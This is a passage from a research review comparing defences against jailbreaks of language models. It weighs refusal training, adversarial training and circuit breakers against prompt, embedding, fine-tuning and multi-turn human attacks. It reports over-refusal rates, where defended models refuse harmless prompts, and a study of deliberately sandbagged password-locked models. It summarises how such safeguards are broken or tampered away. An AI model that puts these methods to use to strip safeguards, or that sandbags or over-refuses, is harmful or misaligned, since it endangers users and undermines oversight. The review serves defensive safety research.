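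The hand-written requests asked about a variant of the device that none of the commercial models in the study reliably treated as dangerous. This is a failure to recognise a kind of harm, and rerouting could fail in the same way, since its protection also weakens on content unlike the harmful examples it was trained on. The automated search is better evidence against training on fixed prompts, because an attacker who can see output probabilities can keep adjusting to the finished model while the training set stays the same.

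The same study tested five existing classifiers, and each also failed against at least one attack. Wang and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models by ASR, while they scored the classifiers by how many harmless requests they would refuse if they were strict enough to block every successful jailbreak. Both approaches had gaps, even in one narrow domain, but the different measures make it impossible to rank them. The study also didn't test any representation-level methods.

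### Refusal later in the answer

Most refusal examples put the refusal at the very start, so the model gets little practice at stopping later. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sent 800 attack queries to each of two Llama-3 chat models. The 8B model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70B model, the counts were 441 and two.

Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), uses a request $q$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat{r}$. It minimises

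$$L = -\log P(r \mid q, \hat{r}_{<k}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{r}|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat{r}_{<t}).$$

In the first term, the model reads the request and a piece of the harmful answer of random length $k$, then learns to continue with the safe answer. In the second, it learns to make "sorry" the next word at every position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model one example of switching away from the harmful answer under the first term and 200 under the second. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful text.

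Yuan and colleagues tested the terms separately on Llama-3-70B. The first term alone cut the success rate of a completion attack, which requires control over the format of the model's input, from 95 to 25 percent. It did not help against PAIR (76 to 78 percent) or requests disguised as code (86 to 88 percent). With both terms, the rates were 4 percent for the completion attack, 24 percent for PAIR and 21.5 percent for requests disguised as code. The average over six attacks was 70.6 percent with ordinary safety training and 8.8 percent with DeRTa, while scores on mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness changed by about a point or less.

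DeRTa matters to the comparison because it shows that training on text doesn't require training on known attacks. Its safety data consisted of 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and included no jailbreak prompts. Like rerouting, it trains on harmful answers and applies its loss throughout them, but that loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to text. It also worked on models almost ten times the size of those in the rerouting experiments.

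The method also caused severe over-refusal, raising the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 18.8 to 64.0 percent. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought that rate down to 18.0 percent but raised the average ASR from 8.8 to 13.2 percent. Yuan and colleagues measured this recovery on the rest of XSTest, so it may not extend to other kinds of borderline prompts. They also trained and tested only on single-turn dialogues, so it is unclear how well the method resists multi-turn attacks.

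### Attacks regenerated during training

R2D2 updates its attacks during training because a fixed set becomes outdated. At each of 500 training steps, Mazeika and colleagues updated eight of the 180 attacks with five rounds of GCG, and every 50 steps they restarted 20 percent of the attacks to keep them varied. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model trained from the same base in a similar way.

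On HarmBench's self-contained requests, GCG succeeded 90.5 percent of the time against Zephyr and never against R2D2. The success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 83.4 to 5.2 percent, although R2D2 had not trained on them. The protection was much weaker against PAIR, whose success rate fell only from 70.0 to 57.5 percent. TAP, a related method in which a language model explores several lines of rewording, fell from 83.0 to 76.5 percent. R2D2 was trained against strings that an optimiser attaches to a request, whereas PAIR and TAP change the request itself.

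A second gap appeared even without an attack, when R2D2 complied with 48 percent of requests that came with a page of context, compared with 1 percent of self-contained requests. Regenerating attacks doesn't help if the requests inside them cover too few situations. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack to generalise.

Developers use the same loop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks, but calls the method alone "not a silver bullet". It describes LAT as a more general form of the loop. According to Yuan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team also built a dataset of borderline requests to limit over-refusal.

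The loop can also train a classifier. In *DARWIN* (2026), an automated attacker disguises each training prompt, tries up to a fixed number of times to make a guard model misjudge it, and stops at the first success. The guard then learns from that example. The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the training also penalises the guard for blocking harmless requests that look suspicious. R2D2 has no such penalty, because its harmless data are ordinary conversations.

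### R2D2 and rerouting on Mistral-7B

Zou and colleagues used R2D2 as their example of adversarial training and ran it through the same ten conditions as the rerouted Mistral.

| Attack | R2D2 | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T: TAP prompts developed against another model | 68.7% | 17.5% |
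| PAIR | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Translation into six languages | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Prefilling | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Vectors added to the activations | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2's advantage on GCG is expected, because the first term of its loss directly opposes the objective that GCG optimises. Its advantage on translated requests is harder to explain and varies by language. R2D2 did much better in Thai (1.7 against 12.8 percent), but rerouting did slightly better in Italian and Zulu.

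The overall gap also appears in the five conditions that require only a chat window (plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, TAP-T, PAIR and translation), where the average attack success rate is 32.8 percent for R2D2 and 12.0 percent for rerouting. But TAP-T and PAIR account for 40 percent of the total difference across the ten conditions, so the result depends heavily on two attacks that HarmBench had already identified as R2D2's weak points.

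Prefilling accounts for another 19 percent. Rerouting and DeRTa both act throughout the answer, and DeRTa lowered the success rate of the similar completion attack to 4 percent on a different model. Much of rerouting's advantage here may therefore come from training throughout the answer. The comparison can't separate that from the effect of using the model's internals.

The difference in capability is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of 6.00 for R2D2, 7.53 for the rerouted model and 7.60 for the Mistral chat model before rerouting. Mazeika and colleagues reported about the same score for R2D2, 6.0, but only 6.5 for the same Mistral model. R2D2's apparent loss relative to that model is therefore 1.6 points in one paper and 0.5 in the other. In their text, Zou and colleagues describe R2D2's decline as "over 8%", which is close to the smaller gap, but the scores in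 their table imply 21 percent.

### What else differed between the two models

The two models differed in much more than whether their training used a loss on activations, and these differences do not all favour the same model.

| | R2D2 | Rerouting | Side it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B base, then supervised fine-tuning only | Finished Mistral 7B chat model | Rerouting on capability, unclear on robustness |
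| Harmful data | Pool of 180 evolving attacks | Harmful requests and full answers from a wide range of categories | Rerouting |
| Training compute | 128 A100-hours | 20 minutes on one A100 | R2D2 |
| Refusals on harmless WildChat requests | 10.6% | 3.4% | R2D2 on ASR |

The starting model probably explains more of the capability gap than of the robustness gap. In HarmBench, Zephyr complied with 83 percent of plain requests and a Mistral 7B model with 46 percent, but under TAP-T the rates were 88.4 and 83.4 percent. That five-point difference before the defences makes it hard to attribute the 51-point difference after them to the starting model. However, Zephyr is an imperfect stand-in for R2D2's starting model because it also went through preference training, which R2D2 skipped.

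Accounting for over-refusal strengthens the case for rerouting. R2D2 refused three times as many harmless requests as the rerouted model and still let through three times as many attacks. If someone weakened R2D2 until it refused only 3.4 percent of WildChat requests, its ASR would probably rise. The compute figures also favor rerouting, although R2D2's 128 hours included teaching a base model to hold a conversation, which Mistral's developers had done before rerouting began.

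The differences in harmful data are more serious, because the gap between the methods might be much smaller, or disappear, if both were trained on the same data. Rerouting might also make better use of the same data, but an experiment that gives each method different data can't show this.

Finally, R2D2 is one model trained against one attack. Its failure on PAIR is good evidence that training on GCG strings doesn't make a model resist rewording, but we can infer little from it about DeRTa, about training on many kinds of attack, or about how much robustness a developer with a large automated red-teaming operation could get by training on adversarial text.

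### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would start every method from the same model, with the same earlier safety training. It would also include a control model given the same harmless fine-tuning but no defence, so that side effects of the fine-tuning aren't blamed on a defence.

In a fair comparison, all methods would receive the same triples of harmful request, harmful answer and refusal. DeRTa's data have this form, and rerouting needs only ordinary conversations in addition. Training one copy of a model with DeRTa's loss and another with the rerouting loss on the same triples would isolate the effect of training on activations much better than the R2D2 comparison does.

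When methods are compared at equal compute, the total has to include the search for attacks, which takes up most of R2D2's compute, and the runs needed to choose settings. A research team usually tunes its own method carefully but takes a baseline's settings from the original paper, even if that paper used a different model.

A fair comparison needs to match over-refusal across models, not just report it. Each method has some control that trades robustness for usefulness, such as the share of borderline examples in DeRTa's data or the weight on harmless text in rerouting. Researchers would adjust these controls until every model refused the same share of harmless requests from a set that none had trained on, before measuring ASR.

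A fair comparison would give attackers the same number of attempts and the same compute against each defence. Running identical attack code isn't enough, because one defence's training loss may oppose the attack's objective, as R2D2's does with GCG's. Attackers should be free to use their attempts and compute on whatever works best against each model.

### Comparisons that come closer

*MixAT* (2025) compares several training methods on Zephyr-7B. One uses text alone, training the model on persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests. CAT perturbs the input embeddings, LAT perturbs the inner layers, and MixAT adds embedding perturbations to the paraphrases. The last column below gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, a stricter measure than the average success rate across attacks.

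| Training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Jailbreaks written by people | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases, text only | 94.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT, retrained | 50.0% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% |
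| LAT, first version | 93.2% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% |
| LAT, second version | 38.4% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The two versions of LAT use different losses to preserve harmless behaviour. The first happens to answer almost the same share of safe prompts as the model trained on paraphrases, so the two are close to a matched comparison. The paraphrase-trained model was more robust to every attack in the table except GCG. The second version of LAT was more robust than either text-only method, but its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 56.2 to 22.9 percent, about what guessing among four options would give.

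On Llama-3-8B, a retrained LAT model and the paraphrase-trained model both answered 84.4 percent of the safe prompts. PAIR succeeded on 37.5 percent of requests against LAT and 22.5 percent against paraphrase training, while TAP succeeded on 20 and 15 percent respectively. LAT did better on plain requests, which succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against it and 22.5 percent against paraphrase training. These results do not support the general claim that training on internal states generalises better to unseen attacks.

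They don't refute it either. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a test of 40 requests, so the difference on TAP would be two requests. The results also depend on the quality of the LAT runs. At least one attack succeeded on 40 percent of requests against a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, compared with 67.5 percent against the retrained one, though the released version also answered fewer safe prompts (63.6 percent). The Zephyr comparison doesn't include rerouting.

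The clearest result is that training on text and training on perturbations complement each other. Paraphrase training worked against rewording but failed against GCG, while CAT did the opposite. Combining them cut the rate of at least one attack succeeding to 15 percent, far below the rate with either method alone. Adding GCG attacks to the training cut it further, to 7.5 percent, but took eight times as much computation.

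*MixAT* also casts doubt on R2D2's best-known weakness, its vulnerability to PAIR. PAIR succeeded against the released R2D2 model on 7.5 percent of requests in *MixAT*'s tests, but on 57.5 percent in HarmBench and 59.9 percent in Zou and colleagues' tests. A weaker attack can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR succeeded against undefended Zephyr more often in *MixAT* (97.5 percent) than in HarmBench (70.0 percent). The formatting around each message could be responsible. It can change how readily a model refuses, and R2D2 refused about two thirds of the safe prompts in *MixAT*'s set-up. Whatever the cause, the large gaps between R2D2 and rerouting on PAIR and TAP-T may depend on how the researchers ran R2D2.

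Hu and colleagues kept more of the training the same across methods. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with circuit breakers, LAT, CAT and a version of MixAT as baselines, and gave every model they trained the same number of updates and the same optimiser settings. They tuned the remaining settings on CAT and reused them for their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), so DAT got no advantage from extra tuning.

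DAT starts with a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 behaviours, Hu and colleagues kept the 16 prompts that worked best against the target model, then trained on the resulting 1,600 prompts with CAT's embedding perturbations. DAT and their CAT baseline share a loss and a training procedure, so the difference between them comes mainly from the prompts. Hu and colleagues report that DAT was considerably more robust than methods that rely on fixed datasets.

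They also prove a bound on what better data can do. Suppose the training loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, in total variation distance. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the expected loss on real prompts and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the expected loss on generated ones. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two can differ by at most 0.1. The difficulty is that nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly for all harmful language. The bound also concerns an average over prompts, and an attacker can look for the rare prompt on which the model does badly.

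DAT perturbs embeddings, so its advantage over circuit breakers can't be attributed to text alone. Target-free LAT outperformed DAT in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that varied perturbations can also make up for narrow training. None of these comparisons matches a model trained only on text with a rerouted one that has the same starting model, harmful data and rate of over-refusal. That experiment could use Hu and colleagues' 1,600 prompts, with their harmful answers and refusals, to train one copy of Llama-3-8B with DeRTa's loss, one with rerouting and one with DAT.

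## When the attacker can reach embeddings or weights

The third premise of the case for training on internals is that its advantage holds against adaptive attackers, but most of the attacks discussed so far were generic. The hardest test is an attacker who has the model's weights and can therefore feed the model any embeddings or retrain it.

### Why an unbounded attack should succeed

An attacker who can only type has to pick tokens from a fixed list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls an exhaustive search of such a space intractable. The gradient gives the direction in which the model's refusal weakens fastest, but a token seldom lies in exactly that direction.

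An attacker who sets the embeddings directly doesn't have this problem. With twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the attacker can adjust 81,920 numbers at once, each by any amount. In Che and colleagues' experiments, an embedding attack took 600 forward passes (runs of the model) and 600 backward passes (gradient computations). GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, but far fewer backward passes.

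A simplified calculation shows why distance matters. Let $s$ be a score for how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying, so that the attack succeeds once $s$ falls below zero. If the attacker shifts the embeddings $e$ by $\delta$ in the best direction, then close to the starting point

$$s(e + \delta) \approx s(e) - g\,\lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the length of the gradient. With $s = 10$ and $g = 0.5$, the attacker has to move 20 units. A defence that doubles $s$ and halves $g$ raises this to 80 units, which is a real gain against an attacker who can move only 30. Without a limit on distance, the attacker simply goes further. LAT and the embedding-based methods train the model only against perturbations up to a fixed length, so they give little reason to expect robustness beyond it.

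Real models are not linear, and a search can stall where the gradient is nearly flat or misleading, so the calculation gives reason to expect success but does not prove it. Still, researchers in other areas of machine learning had found that unconstrained continuous attacks should succeed every time, and Zou and colleagues' low success rates on the rerouted models did not fit that pattern. Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the attack had been weak and reran the test in July 2024 (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*), though they conceded that findings from other areas might not carry over to language models.

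### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler used the released models, the original code and the same HarmBench judge. They changed the attack's search method and starting point, without tuning either. They then scored several answers to each request instead of one.

| Embedding attack | Rerouted Mistral-7B | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
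| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, several answers scored | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is directly comparable to the original evaluation, and its attack success rate (ASR) is 3.6 times the original on Mistral and 5.4 times on Llama-3. The last row also scores the best of several answers instead of a single answer. If each answer had an independent 51.7 percent chance of being harmful, five answers would raise the rate to 97 percent. But someone who runs the model on their own machine can easily generate extra answers, so the last row is closer to what this attacker would achieve.

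Schwinn and Geisler also checked the judge's labels by hand. Among 20 randomly chosen answers, they found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmless, they found three harmful ones. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the ASR.

These results refute the claim that rerouting is highly robust to embedding attacks. They don't show that it is worse than other training, because the same attack also reached 100 percent on three 7-billion-parameter models without circuit breakers (Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral). The test can't rank models that all score 100 percent. Rerouting may still make each success harder to achieve, and it did lower the ASR a great deal under the original, weaker attack. Testing this would require measuring how much computation each success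 takes, or how often the attack succeeds within a fixed distance.

The re-evaluation also casts some doubt on the low success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for another continuous attack, which adds vectors to the activations. Schwinn and Geisler did not rerun that attack, so those figures may be sound, but the embedding figures looked just as good before anyone improved the search.

Schwinn and Geisler agree with Zou and colleagues that the attack is unrealistic against a proprietary model, and they recommend it mainly as a sanity check. If a defence appears to withstand an attacker with no limits, the attack was most likely poor, and the evaluators should look for a better one before they publish.

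### Fine-tuning away the defence

Attackers have this access once a developer publishes the weights, and they can do more than attack the embeddings. Anyone can fine-tune the model, prune it or edit its activations while it runs, all of which researchers call tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The same paper reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have tested it with adversarial fine-tuning before release and published the results.

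Che and colleagues measured how well rerouting holds up. They used eight methods, including rerouting, to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology in Llama-3-8B, then tried to bring it back with five attacks through text and six kinds of tampering. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options on topics related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. Their unlearning score rewards a method for lowering this result and penalises it for damaging the model's general usefulness:

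$$S = \frac{(W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}) - (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})}{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{guessing}}}.$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests. Rerouting lowered $W$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ by only about 0.01, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$, the best of the eight. The table gives the MT-Bench score and the accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack and after the most effective attack of each type.

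| Version of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

RMU pulls activations towards a fixed random vector. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains the model against simulated attackers who fine-tune it.

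Rerouting resisted text attacks but not tampering. Five text attacks it wasn't trained on, including versions of GCG and PAIR, raised accuracy by only two points, while tampering raised it by 40, almost to the level of the original model. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help against either type of attack. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its MT-Bench score shows that it could barely write. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning undid the methods that kept the model useful, and a single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

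Suppressing knowledge is a different task from refusing harmful requests, so Che and colleagues also attacked nine released versions of Llama-3-8B with harmful requests. These versions included the rerouted model, the LAT model and DeRTa, which was trained only on text. The attacks jailbroke all nine. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on every version except one that its makers had uncensored. Neither the models trained on their internals nor the text-trained DeRTa stayed protected against an attacker with the weights.

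*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) searched harder for successful attacks. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. A configuration counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a model that complies but has lost its abilities. Answers were graded with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74.

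Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, including the released rerouting and LAT models. Hossain and colleagues report that such defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering, and that only two of the five, TAR and CRL, brought partial improvements. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 but cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. CRL, a later extension of circuit breaking, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning and other deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

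Embedding attacks did comparatively little to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in this benchmark. This seems to contradict the 100 percent that Schwinn and Geisler found, but the measures differ. Checking only whether any of several answers complied will give a higher figure than grading how specific and convincing the answer is. An embedding attack may break the refusal and still leave the answer vague, whereas fine-tuning can give the attacker a fluent and compliant model for every later request.

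Defences designed to resist fine-tuning have not solved the problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes TAR and another such method, SEAM, as brittle under simple variations of fine-tuning. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant either. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on harmful data, and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, although neither model had an added defence.

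Tampering results are also somewhat informative about closed models. Che and colleagues tested 65 models with suppressed biology knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. On 60, it did at least as well as private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack might achieve. For rerouting, the estimate is very cautious, since tampering recovered 40 points and the text attacks recovered two. If the model stays behind an interface that accepts only text, the two-point figure is closer to the risk its developer faces, at least until a better text attack appears.

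### A rerouted model that resisted tampering

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They trained models to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by editing the activations to match the unlocked model's along one direction at a few layers. On eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this fixed edit recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did.

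When Le and colleagues added rerouting to the lock in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the edit stopped working. It left accuracy slightly below the locked level, a recovery of −11 percent, and neither fine-tuning nor the other interventions in that test recovered more than 19 percent. A more elaborate edit moved the activations almost all the way back to their positions in the unlocked model but still recovered no accuracy. Le and colleagues' explanation is that rerouting acts anew each time the model runs, so later layers disrupt whatever an edit has repaired in earlier ones.

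This explanation works for fixed edits but not for fine-tuning, which can change the weights that do the rerouting. The fine-tuning result is also hard to reconcile with how easily Che and colleagues recovered knowledge from a rerouted model five times the size. The abilities, models and fine-tuning all differed, so it is difficult to say which difference matters. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging configuration against each model, but Le and colleagues used fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method. Their low recovery rate is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

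Rerouting did not remove the ability. With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original's, and deleting the low-rank adapters trained by rerouting restored the ordinary lock. A developer can merge these adapters into the weights before release, which prevents simple deletion but leaves the ability recoverable. Le and colleagues call the ability "gated, not destroyed", and they acknowledge that embedding attacks fitted to each input break circuit breakers.

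They also tested a rerouted, password-locked model that other researchers had released. On multiple-choice questions, their edit seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap. But the model's written text was mostly incoherent, and recovery fell to 35 percent when they required coherent answers. Rerouting therefore gave partial protection here. A tampered model may pick the right option and still be unable to explain it, so Che and colleagues' 66 percent, which comes from a multiple-choice test, may overstate how much useful ability returned. Hossain and colleagues graded written answers, so their results are less open to this objection.

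### Removing the knowledge before training

Fine-tuning can undo rerouting quickly because the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can avoid this by never teaching the model that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the pretraining data and compared the result with circuit breakers. This is the most direct comparison so far between a data method and a representation-level one under tampering. However, filtering removes examples, whereas adversarial data training adds them, and filtering has to be done before pretraining.

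O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining set. The strict filter removed all flagged documents throughout training. The weaker filter did the same except in the final phase, when a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. For comparison, they applied circuit breakers to a model trained on unfiltered data, both alone and together with LAT.

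They measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on that test, so they modified it. In one version, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another, they showed the model each answer separately and compared how likely it found each one.

| Test | Filtered pretraining data | Circuit breakers on the unfiltered model |
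|---|---|---|
| No attack | Better when the options are hidden | Better on multiple choice |
| GCG | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Worse | Better |
| Fine-tuning on dual-use biology | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Quickly loses its effect |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers correctly | Resists answering |
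| Fine-tuning and such a passage together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit breakers performed similarly against text attacks, but filtering held up much better under fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had resisted. The result on Wikipedia articles may matter more in practice, because companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents and could unintentionally remove a circuit-broken model's protection.

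Each of these 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which a small company could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore the knowledge to a filtered model, an attacker first has to find it elsewhere, whereas a rerouted model still contains it and the attacker only has to uncover it.

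Circuit breakers did better than filtering when the prompt supplied the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models could repeat the answer from the abstract, as a model with a search tool might. Models with circuit breakers resisted doing so, because rerouting responds to the content the model is processing, whatever its source. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to worked examples and to attacks on its activations. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

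Changing the data in other ways worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false biology to the last phase of training, hoping to obscure the true facts, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the correct answers on the test.

The experiments were also limited to factual recall in a single field, and the models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering probably suits only some harms. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous depend on precise facts that appear in few documents, but a model needs no rare knowledge to write harassment or a fraudulent email. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered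 ones. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge but not a tendency to comply. Most of the HarmBench requests that involve no specialist knowledge would therefore still need refusal training, rerouting or some other defence, and none of those has yet held up against determined fine-tuning of a model with public weights.

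## When the attacker uses a conversation of several turns

An attacker without the weights can still send the model as many messages as the interface allows. Most of the text attacks in the experiments on rerouting, LAT and R2D2 put the whole request in a single message. A defence that stops those attacks may still fail when the harmful content builds up over several messages that each look harmless.

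### People with a chat window

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested defenses against multi-turn attacks at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, and reported the results in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Their attackers were experienced red teamers, who look for models' failures as a job. Most had tested at least three frontier language models before release. They had only a chat window, so they could not see activations or output probabilities, or write the start of the model's reply.

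The red teamers worked through 240 HarmBench requests and had up to 30 minutes for each attempt. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every full success, and a third red teamer retried the requests where the reviewer disagreed. GPT-4o then discarded some of the successes that people had approved. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and counted the requests that at least one of them broke.

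All four defences started from Llama-3-8B. DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, is the only one whose training loss depends on text alone.

| | Rerouting | LAT | Cygnet | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, people | 51.7% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 87.9% |
| ASR, any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | Not run | 68.3% |
| ASR, best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | Not run | 35.0% |
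| Mean time to a human success | 13.9 min | 17.3 min | 16.5 min | 12.6 min |

Human attackers had a higher success rate than the six automated attacks combined, by 43.4 percentage points on rerouting, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DeRTa. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on Cygnet, a closed model, but the paper that introduced it reported no successes for any text attack. Human attackers jailbroke it on 169 of 240 requests. They succeeded on another 17 by continuing the conversation after Cygnet's circuit breaker had fired, which the API allows but the company's chat page does not. The table excludes those 17.

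This is some of the best evidence available for comparing training on internals with training on text. All three models trained with access to internals resisted the attacks better than DeRTa. Rerouting led DeRTa by 36 points, far more than the sampling error of about 4 to 6 points either way for each rate. But its lead had been 60 points under the automated attacks, and LAT's lead over DeRTa shrank even more, from 58 points to 12.5. Single-turn tests therefore made these methods' advantage look much larger than it was against human attackers.

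The automated attacks also poorly predicted which representation-level method would best resist human attackers. Rerouting and LAT were less than two points apart under automated attack but almost 24 points apart under human attack. Cygnet did better than plain rerouting in the automated tests, but the red teamers broke Cygnet more often.

The study has no figures for people attacking an undefended Llama-3, so its results can rank the four defences but can't show how many human attacks each one prevents. It also doesn't compare the defences at equal rates of over-refusal. The red teamers' comments suggest that this matters. One wrote that LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one, and another said they would not want to use any of the four models. Part of rerouting's lead could come from breaking off more often on all requests, including harmless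 ones.

The final check by GPT-4o probably didn't affect the ranking. It accepted 88 percent of the human-approved successes against rerouting and 94 percent of those against DeRTa. Without this check, the rates would have been about 58 percent for rerouting, 77 for Cygnet, 85 for LAT and 93 for DeRTa.

Besides using more turns, human attackers had more time than the automated ones, could change tactics when something failed, and could adjust how random the model's answers were. Li and colleagues found that 91.6 percent of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but the attackers didn't have to try a single message, so one might have worked for some of those requests. *MultiBreak* (2026) isolates the effect of the number of turns somewhat better by comparing generated single-turn attacks with multi-turn conversations that pursue the same harmful aims. The conversations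 succeeded more often, but the single-turn prompts came from a different generator, so part of the gap may reflect differences in attack quality.

A smaller test covered RMU, the unlearning method that pulls activations towards a random vector. The red teamers had no expertise in biosecurity and spent 240 hours in total on 43 open-ended questions about dual-use biology. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. Their success rate was still lower than on any of the four HarmBench defences, possibly because it is hard to steer a model towards a technical answer without knowing the subject.

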